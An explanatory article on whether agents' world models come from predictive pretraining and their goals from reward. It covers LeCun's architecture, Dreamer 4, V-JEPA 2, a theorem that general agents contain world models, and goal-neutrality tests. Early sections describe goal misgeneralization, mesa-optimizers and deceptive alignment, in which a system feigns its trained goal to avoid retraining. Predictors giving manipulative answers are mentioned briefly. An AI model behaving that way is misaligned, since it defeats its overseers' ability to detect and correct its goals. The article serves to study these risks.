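# Separate origins of world model and objective in self-supervised agents

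## What it means for a world model and a goal to come from different sources

An AI agent, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a web browser, is a system that takes actions in an environment. To act well, it needs knowledge of how its environment works and a goal that determines which outcomes it pursues. Many current agents get these from very different training. Most of the knowledge comes from predicting enormous amounts of data, while the goal comes from a much smaller amount of reward or human feedback, which developers usually add afterwards.

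Some researchers conclude that the world model and the goal stay separate inside the finished agent. In this separate-origins view, prediction supplies knowledge that favours no particular goal, and a small signal derived from reward supplies the goal. If this is true of a given agent, making that agent safe might only require getting one small component right. Otherwise, an engineer could edit what looks like the goal and leave most of what drives the agent's behaviour unchanged.

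### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict part of its data from the rest, with no labels or rewards. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, gives the example of a sentence in which one animal chases another in the savanna, with both animals left blank. To fill such blanks well, a system has to learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope in the savanna, while cats chase mice in the kitchen. The missing words are the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. With video, the system predicts later frames instead of missing words.

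Self-supervised training is meant to produce a world model, the part of a system that represents the state of its environment and predicts how that state changes, often given an action. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the world model as filling in what the sensors miss about the present and predicting plausible futures, including those that would follow from actions the agent is considering.

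Reward is a score for what the agent does. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions from its observations, so that the agent collects more reward. A policy can be a simple reflex or involve planning. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model that developers train on human judgements. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) takes as its standard case a model that undergoes self-supervised pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback.

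An agent's objective, or goal, is whatever its behaviour or internal search aims at, which can differ from what earned it reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this difference with a bottle cap. The cap has a purpose because someone designed it to keep water in the bottle, but nothing inside it searches for ways to do that. A trained agent also has a purpose, which its reward function expresses. Whether it also has a goal, and which one, depends on what developed inside it during training.

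### A delivery robot

Suppose engineers collect months of camera footage from a delivery robot as it moves around a warehouse, along with a log of its wheel commands. They train a network to predict the next stretch of video from the last stretch and the commands. The network can now predict what the camera would show if the robot turned left at the packing station, but its training has not yet involved any reward.

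Then come twenty rewarded episodes. The robot earns 1 if it reaches a parcel and 0 if it doesn't, and in every episode the parcel lies at the east door. Two goals now fit the robot's experience:

- "Fetch the parcel": R_parcel = 1 if the robot reaches the parcel, otherwise 0.
- "Go to the east door": R_door = 1 if the robot reaches the east door, otherwise 0.

In all twenty episodes, R_parcel = R_door. "Go to the east door" is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere. The difference shows up only in a distinguishing environment, where the two goals require different behaviour, such as a morning when the parcel is at the west door. Even after two thousand episodes with the parcel at the east door, both goals would still have earned the same reward.

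The tie has occurred in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is a coin. They always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and competently made their way to the end. But these agents learned from reward alone, with no predictive pretraining, so the experiment leaves open how already having a world model would affect the likelihood of this result.

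### Ways for a learned goal to go wrong

The CoinRun failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over many possible agents, each pursuing some reward function. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over policies treated as mechanisms with no assumed goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). For the robot, this means that its route looks directed at a destination, but the destination is wrong. A robot that drives into a shelf also earns no reward, but it fails because it is no longer competent, which is usually less worrying.

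Hubinger and colleagues consider the more specific possibility that a trained network might itself search over possible actions or plans, comparing them by an objective it has learned. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the one that training used to score it is the base objective. The inner alignment problem is getting these two to match, and the outer alignment problem is getting the base objective to match what the developers want. If the engineers do want parcels, but the robot plans by distance to the east door, the reward was fine and inner alignment failed.

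Deceptive alignment is worse, because the system understands its training, has some other goal, and behaves as it is being trained to behave because doing so serves that other goal. A deceptively aligned robot would have an accurate model of what its engineers wanted, and it too would fetch the parcel from the west door for as long as it predicted that they would otherwise retrain it. Moving the parcel would expose an ordinary proxy goal but might not expose this one.

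### Where the view came from

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, explained where knowledge comes from by comparing intelligence to a cake at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Synced (2019) reports that he switched to the term "self-supervised" in 2018.

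The cake analogy is based on estimates of how much information each kind of learning provides. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) credits reinforcement learning with "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and self-supervised learning with millions. The last figure measures how much the system has to predict rather than how much it usefully learns. For example, a frame of roadside video includes the position of every leaf on the trees. LeCun's own designs try to discard that kind of detail.

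The cake says nothing about keeping the goal separate. That idea enters with the architecture LeCun proposed in 2022, which has a world model, a cost module and an actor among its six parts. The cost module scores how bad a state is for the agent. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and immutable; another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Write s_t for the state at time t, a_t for an action, Pred for the world model and C for the cost. The actor then looks for

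a_0, …, a_{T−1} that minimize C(s_1) + … + C(s_T), where s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

Pred and C are separate functions, so in principle an engineer could swap C and get an agent with the same knowledge and a different goal. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divides the cost into a task objective and immutable "guardrail" objectives that ensure safety. One of his aims is systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He has since left Meta to found a company, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. That company, AMI Labs, still describes agents that plan with a world model "subject to safety guardrails". People build the basic drives into this design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Wollowski (2024) quotes LeCun's position paper of the same name, in which LeCun calls for behaviour "driven by intrinsic objectives" rather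 than by external rewards.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the safety argument in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), which considers a very capable AI made by prediction alone. Reinforcement learning optimizes a world model together with the output channel through which it acts. Prediction, he wrote, leaves "more-or-less just a bare world model", and the remaining work is mostly "building an interface, not building an intelligence". He also argued that the predictor wouldn't start meddling with the world to make its data easier to predict. Each training step changes the model so that it would have done better on data it has already seen. If developers fix the data and its order in advance, this process doesn't favour schemes for influencing later data.

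Byrnes labelled all this brainstorming and hedged it more over time. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which he wrote soon after, describes how a predictor in an interactive environment could begin to give manipulative answers. According to a later note on the original post, he is no longer excited about the direction. He also left open what happens when developers add a little reinforcement learning, as in the case of the delivery robot, with its months of video and twenty rewards.

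### Four claims that can fail separately

Put together and applied to agents like the robot, the view amounts to four claims:

1. Prediction builds the world model, and reward adds little to it.
2. The world model is goal-neutral: it predicts equally well whichever goal the agent has.
3. The goal is small and sits in a separable place, a goal slot, whose content alone fixes the goal, so that changing it redirects the rest.
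4. Engineers can therefore set the goal by hand, or else the goal will by default attach to the concept they intended.

Some of these claims could be true of the robot and others false, so the claim about prediction, though very plausible, is not enough reason to accept the rest.

If the footage never shows the robot carrying a heavy load, the robot learns how it brakes under load only during the rewarded episodes, so part of its world model comes from training with reward. The rest of the view could still hold, since knowledge about braking is useful for any delivery.

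Or suppose prediction built the whole model, but most of the footage comes from the eastern aisles. The robot predicts the east of the building well and the west badly, so its model isn't goal-neutral: it is more useful for "go to the east door" than for "go to the west door". Byrnes noticed a version of this in people, where an entomologist and a botanist can look at the same picture of a garden and learn very different things from it. Ngo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that networks trained only to predict could come to represent goals internally, because language models partly learn to mimic people who have goals.

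A neutral model doesn't guarantee a goal slot either. The twenty episodes might leave habits scattered across the network ("turn right after the packing station") with no single place that holds a destination, and researchers dispute whether trained networks contain anything like a slot. LeCun's architecture has one by design, but the goal's effects can still end up outside it. LeCun proposes that the agent plan its actions at first, then use the results to train a fast policy that reacts without planning. That policy's weights carry the effects of the old cost function, so swapping the cost module wouldn't change what the policy does until someone retrained it.

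Finally, the robot could have a clean slot for its goal, with "east door" in it. The goal would then have failed to attach to the intended concept by default, but engineers who could find the slot might still correct it by hand. Whether a goal attaches correctly by default is therefore a separate question from whether engineers can correct it, and an agent can satisfy one hope without the other.

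### What "small" can mean

When people call the goal signal small, they can mean that it takes few feedback episodes, that the goal takes few bits to specify given the world model, or that training changes few parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A signal can easily be small in one of these senses but not in another.

If the robot's world model already has distinct representations of 1,000 objects and places, picking one as the destination takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Describing a parcel from scratch in pixels would take far more. But a goal that takes few bits to specify can still take a long time to teach. If the destination is a charger in a far corner that the robot almost never reaches by chance, tens of thousands of episodes may pass with zero reward.

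A single episode of feedback can also carry a lot of information about the goal. For example, a supervisor could give the robot a list that ranks 1,000 customers in an arbitrary order of priority. Specifying that order takes about 8,500 bits, and a good world model doesn't reduce that number because nothing in the warehouse predicts the order.

The amount of feedback used in training is also separate from the number of parameters that the training changes. LeCun cites DINOv2, a vision system that learned from images without labels. Its developers froze the network and trained only one linear layer on top, which classified 86.5% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. This changed few parameters, but it used more than a million labelled photographs. The speech recognizer wav2vec 2.0 is a better example of learning from few labels. According to LeCun, it trained on 960 hours of unlabelled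 speech and then on 10 minutes of labelled speech, and it matched the error rate of the previous best system, which had used 100 hours. Neither system is an agent with a goal, so these examples show only that a pretrained network can be adapted to a task by training few weights or using few labels.

The robot's twenty yes-or-no rewards don't help to choose between the parcel and the east door, because both get the same score in every episode. This is true even though the rewards can carry up to 20 bits in total and naming a destination takes only 10.

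### Two opposite conclusions

Some people find the separate-origins view reassuring. LeCun hopes that if knowledge and goal are separate, developers can write the goal themselves and add guardrails that training never changes. A related hope is that a little feedback might be enough to specify the goal without writing it by hand, because a system that predicts the warehouse well probably already has a concept of a parcel. This second hope depends on natural abstractions, which are high-level concepts that many different predictive systems would learn because they summarize the information that matters at a distance.

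Others start from the same separation and find it alarming. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), and rates its plans with a learned model of reward, p(r_t | s_t). Improving the environment model makes the agent more capable, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, it can also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. On this reading, months of video make the robot very good at getting to the east door, whether or not there is a parcel there. Some people worry about hand-written goals too. The LessWrong discussion of LeCun's proposal, under *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, includes the worry that simple hand-written costs would lead a sufficiently advanced system directly to catastrophe, and the question of whether the modules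 that do learn could become mesa-optimizers.

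## Tracing which training signal shaped which part of an agent

The claim that prediction builds an agent's world model and reward adds little to it is about the agent's history, so anyone checking it can start with the record of how developers trained the agent. Some developers publish that record in detail, but for many commercial language models, outsiders have only partial descriptions.

### The procedure

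Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures their error, such as the difference between a predicted video frame and the real one. For each parameter, the training software calculates how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These values make up the gradient, which the software uses to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss can directly shape a component only if its gradient reaches that component. Developers can keep a loss from directly shaping a component by freezing it, which stops its parameters from changing, or by letting other components use its output while blocking the gradient from flowing back into it.

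The tracing then takes three steps:

1. List the agent's components, including anything people wrote by hand and anything a user supplies at run time.
2. For each stage of training, list the losses and the components that each loss's gradient reaches.
3. For each stage, note who or what generated the data.

If the engineers freeze the delivery robot's video predictor and use the twenty rewards to train a small steering network on top of it, reward shapes only the steering network. If they don't freeze the predictor, the same twenty episodes change it too.

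Reward can influence a component through its training data even when no reward gradient reaches it. If the predictor receives no reward gradient but keeps learning from new footage as the robot works, the robot's rewarded trips to the east door will dominate that footage and bias the model towards that side of the building.

The type of loss alone also isn't enough to tell what a component learned. Language models may pick up goals from the people they mimic, and so might a network trained to predict a skilled driver's next move.

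### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft from raw pixels with a mouse and keyboard. Its hardest task is to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 learns first from 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors and then from practice inside its own world model, without interacting with the real game during training.

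The agent has a tokenizer, which compresses video frames, and a large transformer network, which predicts the next compressed frames. Small networks called heads read from the transformer: the policy head chooses actions, the reward head predicts reward, and the value head predicts total future reward. Training has three phases:

1. The tokenizer learns to reconstruct frames with patches missing. The researchers then freeze it, and the transformer learns to predict how the video continues, given the players' actions.
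2. The transformer gets an extra input that names a task, such as mining iron ore. The policy head learns to copy what players did, and the reward head learns to predict when they completed the task. Both losses send gradients into the transformer, which also keeps training on video.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer. The agent practises inside its own predictions, the reward head scores the results, and only the policy and value heads change.

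During phase 2, imitation and reward shaped the network that contains the world model. Hafner and colleagues limited this effect in two ways. First, the parts of the transformer that process video can't read the task input, so changing the task can change the predicted frames only by changing the actions. Second, half of the training clips in this phase came from moments when players completed one of the tasks, and the researchers didn't apply the video-prediction loss to those clips, so that the predictions wouldn't become too optimistic.

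Their success rates give a rough idea of what each signal contributed. An agent that imitated the players from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. Starting from the pretrained world model raised the rate to 16.9%, but that agent had also trained to predict reward, so the increase can't be credited to video prediction alone. Practice in phase 3 raised the rate further, to 29.0%, and raised the rate for diamonds from zero to 0.7%. It added nothing on easy items such as logs, which both versions already collected more than 99% of the time.

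In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much recorded action data the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only some of it. They then scored how closely the predicted video matched the real video, with 0% set by a model trained without actions and 100% by one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on a measure of pixel error and 100% on a measure of structural similarity. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%. When they supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, the model still reached 76% and 80% on the same measures in two other dimensions, for which it had been trained only on unlabelled video. The agent that found diamonds had actions for all its footage, so these results don't show how little labelled data a whole agent needs.

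Researchers can measure how much a gradient mattered by blocking it and training the agent again, which following gradients alone can't do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports this experiment on an earlier Dreamer. One version stopped reward and value prediction from shaping the agent's internal representations, and another stopped the reconstruction of observations from shaping them. The conclusion was that Dreamer rests "predominantly on the unsupervised objective of its world model". This supports the view's claim about prediction, at least for one family of agents whose designers built them around a world model.

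Dreamer 4's goals come from several sources. The rewards come from game events in the recordings. The policy head is first trained to imitate people, and phase 3 penalizes it for moving too far from that imitation policy. The researchers also wrote the route to a diamond as a script of 25 tasks, beginning with logs and planks, which they give to the agent one at a time. The goal signal changes few parameters in phase 3, but it involves a lot of labelled data, because the action and event records cover all the footage.

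### V-JEPA 2: a planner that never sees reward

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used no reward in training. They pretrained a video encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The encoder turns video into an internal representation, and it learns by predicting the representation of masked parts of the video. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. This predictor takes the current representation and a recorded action as inputs and predicts the representation of the next frame, so it doesn't learn to imitate the actions.

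At run time, the user gives the system an image of the goal, and the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches it. Assran and colleagues tested it on Franka robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any data from those robots or training on the specific tasks. The arms could grasp objects and pick and place them, including objects that were new to the system. For longer tasks, the user also had to supply subgoals.

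No part of this system was trained with a reward gradient, which makes it the clearest case for the separate-origins view. The researchers did influence the data, though, by filtering one large YouTube collection for scenes that resembled chosen datasets, including one of kitchen recordings. Pretraining also limits the possible goals, because planning happens in the encoder's representation and a goal image can specify only what the encoder represents. If the encoder doesn't represent a small scratch on a cup, pictures of the cup with and without the scratch specify the same goal.

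### Language models and agents trained on reward alone

A language model usually has no such boundary. In pretraining, the loss for predicting the next piece of text reaches every weight. In reinforcement learning, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and the resulting gradient also reaches every weight, unless the developers freeze some or train a small add-on. Between these stages, many developers also train the model on example answers, which is still prediction, but on data chosen to show the behaviour they want. The effects of prediction and reinforcement learning can be separated only by when each was applied, so the most useful evidence is a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

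A predictor can develop an internal control over something as evaluative as sentiment before anyone gives it a goal. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a network that Radford and others trained in 2017, without any reward, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text.

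An agent trained on reward alone is simpler to trace. In the CoinRun agents, reward-based losses shaped all the weights, and the agents' own play generated the data. Such agents are model-free, meaning they have no component for predicting the environment. Many do predict future reward, but not what they will see next.

| Design | Trained by prediction alone | Also, or only, trained by reward or imitation | Source of the data | Source of the goal |
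|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Tokenizer | Transformer; policy, reward and value heads | Human players, then the agent's imagined play | Reward labels, imitation and a script of tasks |
| V-JEPA 2 | Encoder and predictor | Nothing | Internet video, then recordings of robot arms | An image from the user |
| Language model with reinforcement learning | Nothing, if all weights stay trainable | All weights | Mostly human text, then the model's own answers | The prompt, and whatever training left in the weights |
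| Model-free agent | Nothing | All weights | The agent's own play | The weights, sometimes with a goal as input |

### World models that reward builds

Training on reward can give a model-free agent a partial world model, although a simple reading of the separate-origins view implies that it shouldn't have one, since nothing trained it to predict its surroundings. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019), Daniel Freeman, Luke Metz and David Ha trained agents on reward but hid the real observation at many time steps, and fed in the output of an internal network instead. That network had no prediction loss, but it became a partial model of the environment because the agent needed useful substitutes for the missing observations to earn reward. Li and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Wijmans and others, who found evidence of internal maps in navigation agents that had no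 explicit world model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent competent enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input, and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the shelf, then the door", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

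Competence takes the form of a regret bound, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal ψ up to depth n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ).

A perfect agent has δ = 0. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The bound doesn't require the agent to be rational in any further sense.

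The proof works by asking the agent to choose. Suppose that when the delivery robot drives forward at a ramp, it gets over 70% of the time. Someone who can't see inside the robot wants to recover that number, so they give the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Drive forward now, then get over the ramp at most k times in ten attempts.
- Reverse now, then get over the ramp more than k times in ten attempts.

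Each attempt requires the same action at the ramp, so the robot can improve its odds only by choosing the more likely option, and its first move reveals the choice. At k = 6, the probability of getting over at most six times is about 35%, so a perfect robot reverses. At k = 7, the probability of getting over at most seven times is about 62%, so it drives forward. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from the agent's behaviour alone.

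An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the regret bound limits by how much. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal made of a hundred attempts at the ramp has depth 201. For a perfect agent, the error is then at most about 0.05. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error is about 0.15, the same as for a perfect agent with only ten attempts. So even an unreliable agent must have a good model if it can handle very long goals.

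Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. Its average error fell from 0.171 for agents with little experience and shallow goals to 0.031 for agents with much more experience and deep goals. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model from behaviour, not whether training on reward alone would produce one.

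The theorem doesn't apply to agents that have learned only a single task, which may include the CoinRun agents, or to agents that see only part of their environment, which covers most robots. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent concerned only with the next step needn't have a model at all, because it only has to know which action is best, and that doesn't limit how likely any outcome is. The theorem's error bound can also be too loose to show that an agent has learned about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so a competent robot might know almost nothing about a rare accident.

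Within those limits, the result is evidence against the claim about prediction as a general law. If developers reward an agent for enough different multi-step goals, and it becomes good at them, then it has learned a world model through reward. But an agent trained on a million hours of video before being rewarded may have learned most of its world model from the video.

### Deciding whether a network has a world model

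According to the theorem, the model is in the agent's policy as a whole. A lookup table that listed the right action for every history and goal would therefore count as having a world model, although nothing in it would look like a representation of the world. Li and colleagues instead define a world model as a simplified picture of the world that a simple function can recover from the network's internal activity.

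Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and outputs motor commands, with a layer of internal activity in between. If a linear function of that activity gives, for example, the robot's position on a floor plan, the network meets the basic definition. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the position itself, even if the network had not.

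Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases or qualify the result:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the camera image.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read the position from the motor commands. Otherwise the task itself forces the network to represent it.
- It is *causal* if it helps to determine what the network does, so that overwriting the position changes the motor commands in the way the new position would predict.
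- It is *local* if it works only for some inputs, which they suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

These conditions cover how a network represents the state of the world, but not how actions change that state. An agent needs to know how actions change the state in order to plan, and this is the part that Richens and colleagues recover. A network can also meet the conditions and still produce much of its output in other ways. Li and colleagues note that a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello represents the board internally but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

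### Separate histories and separate functions

Tracing can show that no reward gradient reached V-JEPA 2's encoder, or that one did reach Dreamer 4's transformer, but not whether the trained parts do separate jobs in the finished agent.

Dreamer 4 uses its reward head during training. In the real game, the policy head chooses the actions, using features that imitation and reward prediction helped to shape. Changing the reward head to give the agent a new goal would therefore not affect its actions until someone retrained the policy. The same is true of the fast policy in LeCun's design.

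In a language model, by contrast, reinforcement learning may change every weight but produce most of its effect through a small part of the network that an engineer could find and edit. The training record would look the same if the effect were spread throughout the network. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by changing part of the network and watching what the agent does, as Radford and others did with the sentiment neuron.

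## Testing whether a predictive world model favours some goals

The delivery robot's footage comes from trips someone wanted it to make, so it mostly shows the places and actions those trips needed. This can leave the world model better suited to some goals than others, even without any reward gradient. In a goal-neutral model, this effect should be absent or too small to matter.

### How recorded behaviour biases a predictor

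Let T(s'|s,a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and let π(a|s) be the probability that whoever drove the robot chose a in s. Someone who watches the recordings without knowing the actions sees

T_π(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

The transition probabilities under the drivers' policy, T_π, mix how the warehouse works with what the drivers wanted. A predictor can score well by learning T_π instead of T, the transition probabilities given each action. This can happen even if the predictor takes the action as an input, because it can give that input almost no weight.

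Suppose the robot is in a corridor where one action moves it a metre east (+1) and the other a metre west (−1), and the drivers went east 98% of the time. If the predictor ignores the action, its best prediction is the average step, 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The squared error is then 0.0016 on an eastward step and (−1 − 0.96)² ≈ 3.84 on a westward one, for a mean of 0.078. If the drivers had gone both ways equally often, the best prediction would be 0 and the mean squared error would be 1.0. The drivers' preference for east therefore makes the average penalty for ignoring the action about thirteen times smaller, even though the error on a westward step is close to the worst possible.

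A penalty of 0.078 is still above zero, so with enough footage the predictor would probably learn what the westward action does. If the drivers always go east, the penalty disappears. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the state fully determines the recorded action, a predictor can have zero training error while predicting the same outcome for every action.

Testing on more footage from the same drivers would hardly reveal the problem. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin et al., 2026) measures how much a model's predictions improve when it receives the action, and proves that this improvement can't exceed I(A; S' | S), the information that the action carries about the next state given the current state. In the corridor, that limit is 0.14 bits with the eastward drivers and 1 bit with the balanced ones. The limit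 applies to states and actions distributed as in the recordings, so it doesn't prove that the model will fail on westward steps. A model with a suitable structure could learn them from a few examples.

The bias can also make a planner too optimistic. Bateman and colleagues found that video models trained on successful demonstrations tend to predict a future that looks like the expert's, whatever the action. A planner that used such a model to predict the result of driving west could get a video of the robot arriving at the east door. Hafner and colleagues kept some successful clips out of Dreamer 4's video training to guard against a similar optimism.

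### What AnyGoal tested

Nam and colleagues tested neutrality by training world models on recordings made for one goal and evaluating them on another, with the same physics. They used four simulated base tasks and built eight variants:

- TwoRoom, in which an agent moves through a narrow gap between two rooms. The variant has it follow a triangular route instead.
- Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In Avoid-T, it goes to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it turns the block the opposite way and lays it over the marked T, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the mark.
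- Insert-Peg, in which an arm puts a peg into a slot. The variants have it move around the box without touching the peg, or pull the peg out.
- Cube, in which a robot picks up a cube and places it. The variants have it move without handling the cube, or grip the cube by opposite edges.

A model might fail on a variant simply because it had never seen such positions or actions. To rule this out, the researchers separately checked factors including the agent's position, the block's position and angle, and the action. For each factor, almost all the variant's values had to lie within the range of the training data, no further from its centre than nearly all the training values, and in regions where training values weren't rare. Every factor passed. The researchers wanted variants with rare combinations of these factors, so they then estimated how often each combination of action, agent state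 and object state occurred in training. In Push-T, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, while Avoid-T requires the same positions and movements in different pairings.

They tested five complete world models. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict an internal representation of the next frame, as V-JEPA 2 does, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate video. They also trained three predictors on the true physical state instead of images, so that any failure in these would come from the learned dynamics, not vision. All the models used the same planner, which tries many sequences of actions in the world model, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and searches again around them. A plan succeeded if, within 50 steps, the agent got close enough to the state that a recorded episode had reached 25 steps after the start.

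| Model, trained only on Push-T | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85% | 85% | 32% | 51% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | 41% | 42% |
| DriftWorld | 43% | 0% | 19% | 14% |
| IRASim | 5% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| True state, first predictor | 93% | 100% | 71% | 81% |
| True state, second predictor | 92% | 99% | 67% | 81% |
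| True state, third predictor | 89% | 99% | 54% | 76% |

### Reading the results

Nam and colleagues lead with Avoid-T, on which four of the five complete models do badly, though IRASim could barely plan on Push-T either. Biased dynamics can't be the whole explanation, because the true-state predictors learned from the same recordings and planned almost perfectly. Prediction error also changed little. Over a single prediction of five environment steps, LeWorldModel's error on Avoid-T was 1.42 times its error on Push-T. The Sensorimotor World Model's error rose slightly more, to 1.59 times, yet it planned no worse.

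The difference may lie in what information the models' internal representations contain. The planner compares the predicted representation with that of the goal, which works badly if the representation mostly reflects the block and hardly changes when only the agent moves. The Sensorimotor World Model also learned to infer the action from two successive representations, which encouraged it to represent the agent. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't isolate it. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on a large collection of images and still fell from 74% to 11%, so broad visual training wasn't enough on its own.

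The variants that involve handling objects are better evidence of bias in the dynamics. All three true-state predictors planned worse on Stack-T and Anti-goal than on Push-T. The first predictor's error was 476 times higher on Stack-T and 52 times higher on Anti-goal than on Push-T. These ratios are large partly because its error on Push-T was only about 0.000005. Its planning success also fell from 74% on Insert-Peg to 17% when the task was to pull the peg out.

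Some of this drop may be unrelated to goals. Pulling out a peg could be harder than inserting one for any model, and episodes with more contact are harder to predict. The researchers trained only on the base tasks, so they had no model trained on the variants for comparison.

In a separate, more direct test for the bias, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in states where the expert had little choice of action if it was to reach the goal, such as when the agent was approaching the block in Push-T. We would expect this from the corridor example, but a small change can also be correct, as when the robot is against a wall and most actions do nothing.

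Low prediction error also isn't enough to show that a model will work for planning towards a new goal. On the triangular route in TwoRoom, every model's prediction error over 25 steps was lower than on the base task, yet planning success fell from 89% to 81% for LeWorldModel and from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld. The Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM stayed at 100%.

### The proposed remedy

Recording every action in every state would be impractical, and Nam and colleagues argue that it may be unnecessary. How far the robot rolls after braking depends on its speed, its load and the floor, not on which door it is heading for. If the model learns braking as a separate mechanism with only those three inputs, a trip to the west door can be new to the model even though every input to the braking mechanism is familiar.

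They prove an error bound for this case. Let ε_k be the largest error in the learned mechanism for the k-th part of the state, over the inputs it had in training. If the new task stays within those inputs for every mechanism, the total error is at most √(Σ_k ε_k²). The bound also requires that the model has found the right mechanisms and can tell which regime it is in, such as moving freely, touching an object or gripping it. These two conditions are the hard parts, especially for contact, where one object's motion depends on several others at once. They present the result as a direction for future work and haven't built a model that meets its conditions.

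### Whether broader data removes the bias

Each AnyGoal model learned from recordings of a single task, so the study doesn't show what happens to a model trained on very broad data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, come closer to testing this. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks, using recordings of mixed quality that included human play. They shuffled the actions between examples and divided the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means that the actions make no difference to the error, and they count a model as ignoring actions if its ratio is below 1.1.

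On ten tasks that were new to the model, the ratio was 1.12, barely above that limit. It rose to 2.42 after further training that included 50 episodes of human play per task. Hansen and Wang also reduced the problem without new recordings by sampling equally from each task, so that tasks with long episodes no longer dominated. This raised the ratio on the training tasks by 0.29. These results suggest that covering many tasks doesn't by itself teach a model what each action does in each situation. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the same holds for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

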